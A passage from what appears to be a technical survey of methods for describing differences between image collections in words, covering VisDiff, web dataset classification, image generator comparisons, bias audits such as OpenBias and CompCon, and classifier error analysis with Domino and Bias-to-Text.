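| Images compressed and rebuilt by an autoencoder | 77.4% | 91% |
| Object contours | 73.2% | 82% |
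| Depth maps | 73.1% | 82% |
| Segmentation maps | 69.8% | 75% |
| Long captions | 66.1% | 67% |
| Short captions | 63.8% | 63% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% | 59% |
| New images generated from the short captions | 58.1% | 51% |
| Average colour | 48.5% | 31% |

The contours are outlines without object labels, while a segmentation map labels each pixel as one of 150 classes, such as wall or sky. For average colour, the network receives only a uniform rectangle, but YFCC's images are darker than the others, which is enough for it to score 15 points above chance.

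The shares don't add up to 100% because the transformations preserve overlapping information. For instance, when Zeng and colleagues gave a network both the contours and the labelled boxes, it did no better than with the contours alone.

### Two thirds of the gain

For the long captions, the share is

(66.1 − 33.3) / (82.0 − 33.3) = 32.8 / 48.7 ≈ 0.67.

About two thirds of the above-chance accuracy remains when a paragraph of text replaces the image. This is an estimate for one captioning model, LLaVA-1.5, and one text classifier. Two other classifiers came within 0.3 points on both kinds of caption, which suggests that the captions, rather than the classifier, limit accuracy. A captioner that also described lighting, framing and sharpness might do better, so language could carry more than two thirds. The share also depends on which image-classification accuracy is used for comparison, and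 would be 64% with Liu and He's 84.7%.

Two thirds is too optimistic for set difference captioning, though, because the text classifier can combine many weak clues from a whole paragraph about each image, whereas VisDiff has to express the difference in a few phrases. In an experiment closer to this situation, Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4o 120 long captions from each dataset and asked it to assign new captions to a dataset. They numbered the datasets instead of naming them so that GPT-4o couldn't use prior knowledge of them. It was right for 52.9% of 480 captions, a gain over chance about 40% as large as the network's. A much simpler model, given only the ImageNet objects that a classifier had recognised in each image, reached 52.0%.

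Images generated from captions provide separate evidence that the datasets differ in content. Zeng and colleagues fed the short captions from all three datasets to the same image generator. The new images can't contain compression artefacts from the originals, yet a network still identified the source dataset in 58.1% of cases. When they instead trained a separate generator on each dataset's images, without captions, a network identified the source of the generated images in 77.6% of cases. A generator trained on a dataset's images can therefore reproduce many distinguishing features that the captions leave out.

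### What the captions say about the datasets

To describe the differences in words, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o read 120 captions per dataset and name two distinctive patterns for each. They repeated this ten times with new samples and had GPT-4o condense the 20 patterns per dataset into five. In these summaries, YFCC shows groups of people, city streets and natural landscapes. DataComp shows isolated objects, often in close-up against a plain background, and its captions also point to many logos and other digital graphics. CC lies in between, with furnished rooms, social events and artworks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 produced similar summaries.

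Some of the points don't distinguish the datasets. GPT-4o listed serene scenes for both YFCC and DataComp, and social events for both YFCC and CC. The summaries contain no frequencies, so a reader can't tell which points describe large gaps and which wouldn't meet the definition of a difference.

Zeng and colleagues therefore made two checks. First, they asked LLaVA-1.5 whether each image had each of five features, including white backgrounds and outdoor scenes. The answers confirmed the main pattern. LLaVA-1.5 had also written the captions, so it could have repeated its own mistakes, but it answered from the images, and the researchers checked a few of its answers by hand.

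Second, they ran VisDiff on each pair of datasets. It found that "product images" were more typical of DataComp than of YFCC, and outdoor sports more typical of YFCC than of CC. The description of CC depended on the reference set. CC stood out for home décor, food and furniture when compared with YFCC, but for people at gatherings when compared with DataComp. Both results are consistent with CC lying between the other two datasets, but someone who saw only one of them would get a misleading idea of CC.

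### From differences to filtering choices

Zeng and colleagues link these findings to how each dataset was made. DataComp's creators kept images that resemble ImageNet's, which may explain why its images contain the fewest different objects. They also kept images whose CLIP vectors match those of their captions, which favours pictures that contain text. YFCC's creators did little filtering, but its images come from Flickr, where people upload holiday and family photographs. Advertisements and diagrams are more common on ordinary web pages.

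These explanations are plausible, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test them. One could test them by applying DataComp's filters one at a time to the unfiltered pool and comparing the images that pass with those that don't.

Liu and He's results offer some indirect support. LAION, like DataComp, comes from Common Crawl and was filtered with CLIP. When Liu and He replaced YFCC with LAION, so that the network had to separate CC, DataComp and LAION, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 62.8%. A classifier that always recognised CC and guessed between the other two would have reached 66.7%. Images from the same source and a similar filter are thus hard to tell apart. However, DataComp and LAION also have similar image sizes, and size might matter more than content.

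### Traces of resizing

Networks usually receive images of a fixed size, such as 224 × 224 pixels. A small image becomes blurry when enlarged to that size, and a large one loses fine detail when shrunk. Datasets with different typical image sizes could therefore remain distinguishable after resizing, whatever their images show. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that this is the main reason networks are so good at telling YFCC, CC and DataComp apart.

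They trained three networks on the task, which reached 84% to 87% accuracy, and then showed them computer-generated textures with no recognisable content. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of 1,000 textures measuring 100 × 100 pixels to DataComp, whose images predominate at that size. At 640 × 640 pixels, where CC predominates, they assigned 49% to 57% to CC. The networks therefore respond to size, but the textures contained no other cues, so the test doesn't show how much the networks rely on size when an image has recognisable content.

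In a second experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 × 224, to make the traces more alike. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%. Some of this drop may come from the loss of real detail. The size of the drop may also depend on the amount of training data. Saleknia and Sabokrou used 10,000 images per dataset, while Liu and He used a million and still got 78.4% after reducing the images to 64 × 64.

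The third experiment trained networks only on the detail that resizing removes. The researchers resized each image to 224 × 224, returned it to its original size and subtracted one version from the other. Networks trained on these residues reached 88% to 89% accuracy, higher than networks trained on the images themselves. A residue still has some content, because it consists largely of fine edges. It may also make an image's original size easier to detect than ordinary resizing does. An image smaller than 224 × 224 loses very little when enlarged and shrunk again, so its residue is almost blank.

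Saleknia and Sabokrou propose clustering as a way to measure differences in content alone. They encoded the images with DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, and sorted the vectors into three clusters without using the dataset names. Even with the best possible matching of clusters to datasets, only 47% of the images were in the cluster matched to their own dataset. They conclude that the datasets differ far less in content than the networks' accuracy suggests.

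The caption results contradict the stronger version of this claim. A text classifier reached 66.1% on captions, which contain no traces of resizing except where blur may have affected the captioner's choice of words. A low clustering score is also compatible with large differences in frequency. Suppose outdoor scenes made up 60% of YFCC and 30% of DataComp. Assigning every outdoor image to YFCC and every other image to DataComp would be right only 65% of the time, but a gap of 30 percentage points would be an important finding in an audit.

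If resizing traces account for part of the 82.0%, captions preserve more of the difference in content than the table suggests. If accuracy without the traces were 70%, roughly what the networks reached after the double resizing, the long captions would keep 89% of the gain over chance instead of 67%. This is only an illustration, because the two studies trained their networks differently. Zeng and colleagues tried to rule out such traces with the autoencoder, which lowered accuracy by less than five points, but an image blurred by enlargement will probably still be blurry after an autoencoder has rebuilt it.

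The same traces could affect VisDiff's ranker. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 47 image encoders, in which CLIP and its relatives stored more information about image processing than other encoders did. A simple classifier could identify the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing from the best ones' vectors more than 80% of the time. In a collection of Flickr photographs, 70% of an image's ten nearest neighbours in CLIP's space came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 54% for DINOv2.

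Ramos and colleagues compared images with images, so it is still unclear whether the traces also shift an image's similarity to a sentence. If they do, "product images" could score higher on DataComp partly because product pictures on the web tend to be small and heavily compressed. A user could check this by giving all images in both sets the same size and compression before ranking, then seeing whether the AUROC drops.

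### Memorable and forgettable photographs

Dunlap and colleagues also applied VisDiff to a difference that seems harder to put into words. Each image in the LaMem dataset has a memorability score, based on how well people recognised it when it reappeared in a sequence. They used the most memorable quarter as the target set and the least memorable quarter as the reference set, then swapped them. The 25 best descriptions of memorable images include "close-up of individual people", "tattoos on human skin" and "humorous elements". Those of forgettable images include "sunsets and sunrises", "agricultural fields" and "urban cityscapes".

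They then used all 50 descriptions as a classifier. CLIP compared each image with every description, and the image counted as memorable if the most similar description came from the memorable list. The classifier was correct for 89.8% of what the paper calls the LaMem test set.

The paper doesn't specify whether that set included the middle half of the scores, which VisDiff had not used, but it probably didn't. If it did, and the dividing line was the median, reaching 89.8% overall would require about 80% accuracy on the middle half, even with perfect accuracy on the top and bottom quarters. That would be hard, because many images in the middle half are so close to the median that a few more or fewer correct responses would change their label. The 89.8% therefore most likely describes the easy cases, and accuracy on ordinary photographs would be lower.

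The figure also applies to the 50 descriptions together, so it doesn't confirm any one of them. Seven of the 25 memorable descriptions contain the word "humorous", and seven of the 25 forgettable ones mention landscapes. CLIP may match almost any close-up of a person with one of the humorous descriptions because the alternatives are fields and skylines. A classifier with just two descriptions, "a person" and "a landscape", would show how much the other 48 contribute.

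*Explaining Datasets in Words* (2024) supports the general pattern with a different method. It describes a model trained on captions of the LaMem images, which were split at the median memorability score, so the middle half was included. The model associated tranquil scenes with forgettable images and specific emotions or expressions with memorable ones. The paper gives no accuracy for this model, so it is unclear how well the pattern holds near the median.

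Part of an image's memorability may not depend on its subject. *Correlates of Image Memorability in Vision Encoders* (2025) reports that people remember images better when they are hard for a neural network to reconstruct, and less well when their patches resemble one another. A picture of a calm sea at sunset is both a landscape and very uniform. "Serene beach settings" could therefore be a good description of forgettable images even if people forget them because they lack detail. Comparing how well people remember plain and cluttered beach scenes could test this.

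### Subjects, textures and weak clues

Captioning models learn mainly to describe the subject of a picture, so captions preserve most of a difference in subject. The most and least memorable images differ largely in subject, with close-ups of people and objects in one group and distant views in the other. Dunlap and colleagues give no accuracy for a network trained directly on the same images, so it is still unclear how much of the difference the description captures.

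The web datasets differ in subject, but also in details that captions seldom mention. Zeng and colleagues cut each image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and shuffled them, which destroys the layout of the scene and breaks up most objects. A network trained on the shuffled squares still came within about two points of its accuracy on intact images. The shuffled images therefore keep nearly all the information the network needs, although a caption could describe little in them beyond colours and textures.

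A difference can also consist of many small shifts. Imagine 100 independent traits, each present in 55% of one set and 45% of the other. A description of any one trait would have an AUROC of only 0.55, even with perfect detection. But a network that counted the traits in each image could identify the right set about 84% of the time. VisDiff would return a list of true but weak descriptions, none of which would explain the network's accuracy.

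## Stable Diffusion 1 and 2: finding the habits of image generators

The web datasets differ partly because people collected different kinds of pictures for them. Comparing image generators can avoid this problem, because a researcher can give two models the same text prompt. Dunlap and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in two major versions in 2022. They used images from version 2.1 as the target set and images from version 1.4 as the reference set.

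### Why the prompts should match

Suppose someone had instead collected pictures that users had made with each version. If users of the newer version happened to ask for more portraits, VisDiff would report "portraits", which describes the users and not the model. Let f_A(p) and f_B(p) be the chances that the two models' images for prompt p show some trait, and let w_A(p) and w_B(p) be the share of each prompt in the two collections. The gap between the sets is

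Σ w_A(p) f_A(p) − Σ w_B(p) f_B(p).

If both models receive the same prompts, the shares are equal and the gap becomes

Σ w(p) [f_A(p) − f_B(p)],

an average of the differences between the models on the same prompt. Apart from chance, whatever gap remains is an effect of replacing one model with the other. The comparison of ImageNet with ImageNetV2 could not support a causal conclusion like this. It still doesn't reveal which change to the model, such as new training data, had the effect.

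For the proposer, Dunlap and colleagues sampled the images in pairs that shared a prompt. Two independent samples of 20 images would come from different prompts, so one might contain apples and the other dogs. They also showed GPT-4 the prompt above each pair of captions, so that it could see where an image departed from its prompt. In their example, the prompt asks for red apples on a tree with green leaves. One caption describes a tree full of red apples, and the other describes a tree with both red and green ones. For this comparison they used LLaVA-1.5's longer captions because they wanted more detail.

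They report no change to the ranker, which doesn't take into account that both models were given the same prompts. It may compare one model's sunset with the other's pencil sketch, and such variation between prompts obscures the difference between the models. One could instead count how often the newer version's image is more similar to the description than the older version's image for the same prompt. If the similarities follow normal distributions and the prompt accounts for half of their variance, an AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to 77% of prompts. If the prompt accounts for four fifths, it corresponds to 88%.

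### Results on new prompts

VisDiff proposed descriptions based on 1,634 images from each version, generated with PartiPrompts, a set of prompts for testing image generators. Dunlap and colleagues then scored the best descriptions on images generated from 10,000 prompts in another collection, DiffusionDB.

| More typical of version 2.1 | AUROC, PartiPrompts | AUROC, DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|
| Vibrant colours | 0.72 | 0.70 |
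| Colourful, dynamic collages of shapes or items | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Strong colour contrast | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Reflective surfaces | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Artworks on stands or in frames | 0.64 | 0.66 |

No score changes by more than 0.02. If the versions did not differ, the AUROC of a description fixed in advance would have a standard deviation of about 0.01 on the first set and 0.004 on the second, so chance can't explain these values. The second set also excludes the images that suggested the descriptions, which removes a weakness of the standard algorithm.

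However, the same CLIP model scored both sets, so the new prompts can't show whether CLIP is responding to the colours or to some other feature. Finding out requires measuring the colours without CLIP.

### Saturation and white borders

Dunlap and colleagues checked this by computing the images' average colour saturation. On PartiPrompts, it was 112.61 for version 2.1 and 110.45 for version 1.4. On DiffusionDB, it was 97.96 for version 2.1 and 93.49 for version 1.4. The newer version's images are more saturated on both, but only by 2% and 5% respectively.

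Saturation probably explains little of the CLIP result. If scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.70 requires the two means to differ by about 0.74 standard deviations. The saturation gap of 4.47 on DiffusionDB would be that large only if the standard deviation of saturation across images were about 6, which is implausibly low for a collection with both muted and brightly coloured pictures. The gap is also twice as large on DiffusionDB as on PartiPrompts, yet the AUROC for "vibrant colours" is slightly lower on DiffusionDB. CLIP's scores may instead reflect contrast or the number of different colours. People may also call a picture vibrant for those reasons, so the description could still be right, but the saturation figures support it only weakly.

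The evidence for frames is better. Dunlap and colleagues used an edge detector to search the 512-pixel-wide DiffusionDB images for straight white lines 5 to 20 pixels thick and more than 300 pixels long. They found such lines in 13.6% of the images from version 2.1 and 5.4% of those from version 1.4. The difference is clear, and few people would have thought to test for it without VisDiff.

The edge detector and CLIP measure different things, though. A gap of 8.2 percentage points would give a perfect detector an AUROC of only 0.54, below the 0.66 for "artworks on stands or in frames". The edge detector misses black and gold frames, and CLIP may also give high scores to images that merely look like paintings. We can therefore conclude that white borders are about two and a half times as common in version 2.1, but we can't conclude the same about frames in general.

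### The generation settings

Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step. To make the image follow the prompt, it predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with a negative prompt that lists unwanted features, and combines the predictions as

ε = ε_negative + g (ε_prompt − ε_negative).

The guidance value g controls how strongly the prompt affects the image. Dunlap and colleagues set it to 7.5 for both versions. Strong guidance tends to increase saturation and contrast, but it may not affect both models equally. At another value, the colour difference could grow or disappear.

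Their negative prompt lists 37 terms, including "cropped" and "out of frame". Avoiding those terms might make a model more likely to draw a complete picture with a border around it. The two versions also use different text encoders, so the same list can affect them differently. The white borders may therefore result from the negative prompt rather than version 2.1's default behavior. Repeating the comparison without a negative prompt, and at several guidance values, would settle both questions.

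### OpenBias: auditing one model

*OpenBias* (2024) presents a method that needs only one generator. Earlier bias audits mostly tested a fixed list of traits such as gender and race, whereas OpenBias has a language model propose what to test:

1. Llama 2 reads a set of captions and proposes biases that might appear in images of them, each with a question and possible answers. For a caption about a chef, it might propose gender, with the answers "man" and "woman".
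2. The generator produces images from the same captions, ten for each of 100 captions per bias.
3. LLaVA-1.5 answers the question for every image, and the method counts the answers.

The severity of a bias depends on how unevenly the k possible answers occur. If answer i has share q_i, the score is

severity = 1 + (Σ q_i log q_i) / log k,

which is 0 when all answers are equally common and 1 when every image gets the same answer. If nine out of ten chefs are men, the severity is 0.53. The score doesn't show the direction of the bias, so nine women out of ten would give the same value.

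*OpenBias* applies the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2 and XL and reports both familiar biases and ones that nobody had investigated before. It reports that its counts agree with those from FairFace, a classifier for the gender, age and race of faces. But FairFace can't check the new biases, which are the main reason to use an open-ended method. For a broader check, people also judged the generated images. The method's severity scores differed from theirs by 0.15 on average, and its most common answer matched theirs in 67% of cases.

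With two possible answers, an error of 0.15 can be the difference between an even split and a split of 72 to 28. The same error matters less near the upper end of the scale, where it is the difference between a share of 90% and one of about 85%. The 67% agreement rate is a bigger problem for an auditor, because the method and the people disagreed about the most common answer in a third of cases.

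OpenBias also proposes its questions before it sees any image, so it can miss biases. *MineTheGap* (2025), which searches for prompts that produce biased images, gives an example. For the prompt "A hedgehog nestled in a handwoven rattan basket", OpenBias proposed the type of animal and the material of the basket, then discarded both because the prompt specifies them. That left it nothing to test, although the images were biased by *MineTheGap*'s own measure. Across 200 such prompts, OpenBias ended up with only 19 different biases.

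On its own benchmark, *AutoDebias* (2025) reports 31.1% accuracy for OpenBias and 91.6% for a vision-language model that looks at the generated images. The benchmark includes details such as spiky hair and sleeve tattoos, which OpenBias was not designed to find, and human annotators removed the ambiguous images, so the test favours the newer method. Still, proposing biases after looking at the images has a clear advantage for traits that the prompt gives no reason to expect.

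*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) starts with a chosen bias and searches for prompts that produce it. A language model writes the prompts word by word, while classifiers examine half-finished images and steer its wording towards the bias. This can expose a bias that ordinary prompts don't trigger, but only for traits that the classifiers already recognise.

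### Differences that depend on the prompt

VisDiff averages over all prompts, so it can miss a large difference that occurs with only a few of them. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor, CompCon, which looks for a visual trait together with the kind of prompt that triggers it.

CompCon generates three images per prompt with each model and arranges them in a grid with one row per model. GPT-4o lists traits that appear more often in one row. CLIP then compares the images for the same prompt, so the ranking now uses the pairing too. A prompt counts as divergent if the first model's images have a similarity to the trait that exceeds a threshold and is at least 0.05 higher than that of the second model's images. GPT-4o then describes what the divergent prompts have in common, writes 25 new prompts that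 fit the description, and revises the description based on which of them diverge.

In a comparison with SDXL-Lightning, another open generator, PixArt-Alpha tended to add wet streets to bleak urban scenes and flames to scenes of strong emotion. The share of new prompts that produced wet streets only in PixArt's images rose from 8% with the first description of the prompts to 52% with the final one. Each figure comes from about 25 prompts, and CompCon keeps the description with the highest share, so 52% is probably somewhat too high. But the increase is far too large to result from that selection alone.

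The description can also give the wrong trigger. According to one CompCon description, menacing figures appeared when a prompt gave emotions to objects. But most of CompCon's new prompts, such as "horrified hamburger" and "nervous notebook", were also alliterative, which the description left out. Finding out which of the two matters would require prompts with emotions but no alliteration.

To measure accuracy, the researchers built 60 comparisons with known answers. They used one generator for both sets of images and added a trait, such as neon colours, to some of the prompts for one set. In each comparison, 50 prompts had the added trait and 200 were the same for both sets. On VisDiffBench's scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, CompCon's top descriptions averaged 0.60 and VisDiff's averaged 0.47. When only the best of five descriptions counted, the averages were 0.68 and 0.62.

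Part of CompCon's lead may come from GPT-4o, which saw the images directly, whereas VisDiff relied on captions from the older LLaVA-1.5. When two small open models replaced GPT-4o, CompCon's score fell to 0.39 for the top description and 0.43 for the best of five, both below VisDiff's scores. Dunlap and colleagues write in the CompCon paper that this version still outperforms the other methods, but that is true only for describing the prompts.

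The researchers also checked for false positives by scoring five random traits on ten of the comparisons. At most 1% of prompts counted as divergent for a random trait, compared with 15% for real traits. In actual comparisons CLIP made more visible mistakes, such as marking a prompt as divergent for "formal attire" when both images showed it. The researchers had to inspect the results by hand to choose thresholds.

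### One model or two

OpenBias in effect compares a generator with an even distribution of answers, while VisDiff and CompCon compare it with another generator. If two models both show 95% of nurses as women, comparing them won't reveal the bias. An even distribution is a poor standard for many traits, such as the color of bananas, because we don't expect a generator to make equal numbers of yellow and blue ones.

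When the CompCon researchers ran OpenBias on their prompts, it found age and gender biases but not the wet streets or the flames. It also failed to propose the more specific pattern that SDXL-Lightning often gives glasses to women in office jobs. These differences are hard to guess from a prompt but visible when images from two models appear side by side. The comparison costs about $0.50 to find the traits and $0.02 for each revision of a prompt description.

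Numerical scores are still useful for tracking known problems over time. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found only a marginal improvement in bias across Stable Diffusion releases from 1.1 to 3.5. But a bias score can't show that a new version has started to put white borders around its pictures.

### The generators of 2026

Newer generators remain easy to tell apart, but much of the difference is still hard to put into words. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared HiDream-O1-Dev, FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512. These were the four highest-ranked open models in June 2026 on the Text-to-Image Arena, a website that ranks generators by people's votes on anonymous images. Each model made four images for each of 1,000 prompts based on ImageNet classes. The researchers trained classifiers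 to identify which model made an image, a task where guessing would be right 25% of the time. They tested the classifiers on 200 classes that were not in the training data, and on a different kind of prompt that describes relations between several things.

| What the classifier receives | New ImageNet classes | Different kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 100.00% | 98.94% |
| 38 texture statistics | 99.76% | 99.07% |
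| Surface colours without lighting | 99.75% | 97.73% |
| Depth maps | 87.72% | 70.50% |
| Captions of the background | 71.78% | 62.47% |
| Captions of the style | 68.78% | 58.19% |
| Object masks | 59.50% | 46.73% |

The background captions keep 62% of the gain over chance, close to the two thirds that long captions kept for the web datasets. That is a large share, given that the shared prompts had already removed most differences in subject, which captions describe best. But a classifier given each image at only 2 × 2 pixels reached 84.74% accuracy, higher than with any of the captions.

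To find out what the captions reveal, Peng and colleagues looked at the words that a simple text classifier relied on. For backgrounds, captions from three different captioning models yielded the same words: "window" and "brick" for HiDream, "warm" for FLUX.2, "sunlit" for HunyuanImage, and "dark" and "green" for Qwen-Image. The words come with weights but not frequencies, so although "dark" separates Qwen-Image from the other three models, it may not apply to most of its backgrounds.

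Direct measurements also reveal differences that the captioning model was not prompted to describe. Qwen-Image draws the largest objects on average, and HunyuanImage has a wider field of view than the others. Both differences are easy to state in a sentence once measured, but VisDiff could propose them only if the captions mentioned object size or camera angle.

Real photographs aren't made from prompts, so a comparison with them loses the advantage of shared prompts. When Peng and colleagues passed 10,000 ImageNet photographs through their image classifier, it gave FLUX.2 an average probability of 89%. The classifier had to divide its probability among the four generators, so this result doesn't mean that FLUX.2's images look real. A classifier that used only texture, colour and similar statistics slightly favoured HiDream.

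One could match the subjects by captioning each photograph and using the caption as a prompt, but this introduces the captioning model's habits. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) gave captions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o to the same image generator. A classifier given only the resulting images identified the captioning model 49.85% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A difference between a photograph and its generated counterpart may therefore come partly from the caption.

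People, too, have described how generated images differ from real ones. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Chatzimparmpas and Nakamura (2025) showed 450 generated and 149 real images to 50,444 participants and collected their judgements and 34,675 comments. They drew up a taxonomy of visible errors and found that the type of error affects how well people recognise a generated image. The taxonomy covers mistakes in single images, which an automatic comparison of whole sets could easily overlook if each mistake is rare.

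Peng and colleagues tested whether a description helps people, too. They showed 69 participants nine images from each of two generators and asked them to assign ten new images to the right one. The participants were right 62.61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another 61 people did the same task with one added sentence that told them to compare style, texture and background, but not how the generators differ in these respects. They were right 71.64% of the time. The same experiment with VisDiff's descriptions of Stable Diffusion would show whether "vibrant colours" or "artworks in frames" helps people recognise version 2.1.

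## Image classifiers: what their errors have in common

Image generators can be compared using the same prompts, but there is no similar control when comparing a classifier's errors with its correct answers. The two sets of images may differ in subject, image quality or how many labels are wrong, and a description of the errors can pick up any of these differences.

### People in ImageNet photographs

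Dunlap and colleagues used VisDiff to study the errors of two standard ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. The target set contained the images both models got wrong, and the reference set contained correctly classified images. The top two descriptions were "humanized object items" and "people interacting with objects".

To check the result, they used the object detector DETR to find images that show people. They limited the check to classes where roughly half the images show people.

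| Model | Accuracy with people | Accuracy without people | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.24% | 69.96% | 2.72 |
| ResNet-101 | 68.75% | 72.30% | 3.55 |
| Both combined | 74.86% | 77.32% | 2.46 |

The decline is given as 3 to 4% in the paper's text, but the gaps in its table range from about 2.5 to 3.6 percentage points. The check is also less specific than the description, because the detector counts anyone in the picture, including a passer-by who isn't touching anything.

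Limiting the classes was a sensible precaution. Suppose a model is right on 60% of tool images and 90% of animal images, whether or not a person is present. Suppose also that people appear in half of the tool images but only a tenth of the animal images. With equal numbers of tools and animals, accuracy would be 65% on images with people and 79% on the rest, even though people make no difference within either group. VisDiff's own comparison mixed all the classes, so its descriptions may partly reflect which classes are hard to classify.

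VisDiff's result is evidence that people are more common among the errors, and the detector check is evidence that the models are less accurate when people are present. Neither shows that people cause the errors, because photographs with people may also be more cluttered or show the labelled object at a smaller size.

For a fixed set of images, a trait is more common among a classifier's errors than among its correct answers exactly when the error rate is higher on images with the trait than on images without it. But the difference in how common the trait is and the difference in error rate can have very different sizes. If half of the images show people, ResNet-50's accuracies imply that people appear in 52.2% of its errors and 49.0% of its correct answers. Even a perfect detector of people would distinguish errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.516.

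Suppose that 1% of images have some rare trait, and that a model gets half of these wrong but only 10% of the others. The trait would appear in 4.8% of the errors and 0.6% of the correct answers, for an AUROC of 0.521. That is almost the same as the AUROC for people, although accuracy is 40 points lower on images with the rare trait and less than 3 points lower on images with people. To learn how much worse a model does on images with a trait, an auditor must therefore sort the images by that trait and measure accuracy, as Dunlap and colleagues did.

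### Where CLIP beats ResNet

VisDiff can also compare two classifiers. CLIP can classify images by assigning each one to the class whose name has the vector most similar to the image's. It reached 72% accuracy on ImageNet this way, without training on the dataset's labels, compared with 75% for ResNet-50. Dunlap and colleagues looked at the 100 classes in which CLIP had the largest lead over ResNet-50. Their target set was the images that CLIP got right and ResNet-50 got wrong, and their reference set was all the others. The top descriptions included "close-ups of everyday objects", "brands and specific product labeling" and, again, "people interacting with objects".

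VisDiff was also run on individual classes. For tobacco shops, where CLIP's accuracy was 96% and ResNet-50's was 50%, the images that favoured CLIP more often showed a sign hanging from a building. For pot pies, where the accuracies were 98% and 66%, they more often showed the food's size in comparison to coins.

The tobacco shop result is plausible because CLIP responds to written words, and a shop's sign may name what it sells. The same ability can cause errors, such as classifying an apple labeled "iPod" as an iPod. The coins are harder to explain. With 50 validation images per class, the accuracies imply that CLIP alone was right on 16 or 17 pot pies, so two or three pictures with coins could produce this description.

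The design also makes it hard to attribute the differences to CLIP's strengths. The reference set includes images that both models got right, so "people interacting with objects" may only reflect ResNet's difficulty with people. Using the images that only ResNet got right as the reference set would give a clearer answer. VisDiff's ranker is also from the CLIP family. The target set contains only images that CLIP places close to their class name, which may raise the score of any description that resembles that name.

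### Waterbirds and CelebA

Nobody knows in advance what ResNet's errors on ImageNet have in common, so these descriptions can't be marked right or wrong. Researchers therefore test such methods on datasets with a known spurious correlation. Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training images, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background. CelebA contains over 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The usual task is to recognise blond hair, which is much more common among its women than its men.

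A classifier can have high average accuracy and still do badly on some groups of images. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) reports that an ordinary classifier averages 97.3% on Waterbirds but only 62.6% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, a figure known as worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, the average is 94.9%, and accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and sex is 47.7%. A method that finds the cause of these errors should report something like "forest" for the misclassified waterbirds, "water" for the misclassified landbirds and "man" for the misclassified blonds.

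### Domino

The first method to describe slices in words was Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues' *Domino* (2022). It finds clusters of images first and names them afterwards:

1. CLIP encodes every image in a validation set.
2. A statistical model divides the images into clusters. Each cluster has a typical image vector, a typical true label and a typical prediction.
3. For each cluster, Domino averages the image vectors and subtracts the average vector of the cluster's most common class. It then searches a large list of phrases for the one whose vector has the highest dot product with the result.

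The subtraction in the last step removes what all images of the class share. For waterbirds in a forest, it should remove "bird" and leave "forest". In the second step, the weight of image i in cluster j is proportional to

P(j) · P(z_i | j) · [P(y_i | j) · P(ŷ_i | j)]^γ,

where z_i is the image's vector, y_i its true label and ŷ_i the classifier's prediction. If γ is zero, Domino clusters the images by appearance alone. A larger γ favours clusters with the same kind of error, such as landbirds that the classifier calls waterbirds.

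Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The slices were rare subclasses, groups that did not fit a correlation in the training data, or groups with many wrong labels. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the slice's exact name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice, and in the top ten in 49% to 57%. Because Domino missed most of the slices, Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool could give users a false sense of security.

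For slices that break a correlation, Domino's clustering did worse than a very simple baseline that sorts images by true label and prediction. The likely reason is that the errors already form the slice, so further clustering can only split it up. If a classifier relies on water to identify waterbirds, for example, most of the landbirds it misclassifies will be on water. VisDiff's split into errors and correct answers may be enough for a flaw of this kind. Clustering is more useful when the errors have several unrelated causes, because each cause may account for too few errors to stand out.

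### Bias-to-Text

Kim and colleagues start from the text instead. Their method, Bias-to-Text, writes a caption for every misclassified image of a class and extracts common keywords from the captions. It then scores each keyword k with CLIP:

score(k) = mean similarity to the misclassified images − mean similarity to the correct ones.

Bias-to-Text scores keywords by a difference in means, which Dunlap and colleagues tried as an alternative to AUROC. It compares errors with correct answers within one class, so a difference in difficulty between classes can't produce a keyword, as it could when VisDiff compared ResNet's errors with its correct answers.

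The table shows some of the keywords for an ordinary classifier and for one trained with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the error on the worst group instead of the average error. The published scores are presumably cosine differences multiplied by 100.

| True class of the misclassified images | Keyword | Ordinary training | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | man | 1.06 | not found |
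| Waterbird | bamboo forest | 3.61 | not found |
| Waterbird | forest | 2.27 | 1.97 |
| Landbird | seagull | 3.10 | 1.85 |
| Landbird | beach | 2.45 | 1.15 |
| Landbird | water | 1.51 | 0.67 |

The method therefore recovers the known correlations in both datasets. Uninformative words such as "bird" score close to zero. Kim and colleagues tried five captioning models, and all five led to "man", "forest" and "beach".

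However, the highest-scoring keyword for landbirds wrongly refers to seagulls, which are waterbirds and should not be among the misclassified landbirds. The captioning model evidently mistook landbirds by the sea for waterbirds, as the classifier did, and CLIP then gave the keyword a high score. A user who knows about the water backgrounds will understand what happened, but on a new dataset such a keyword would suggest that the classifier has trouble with seagulls.

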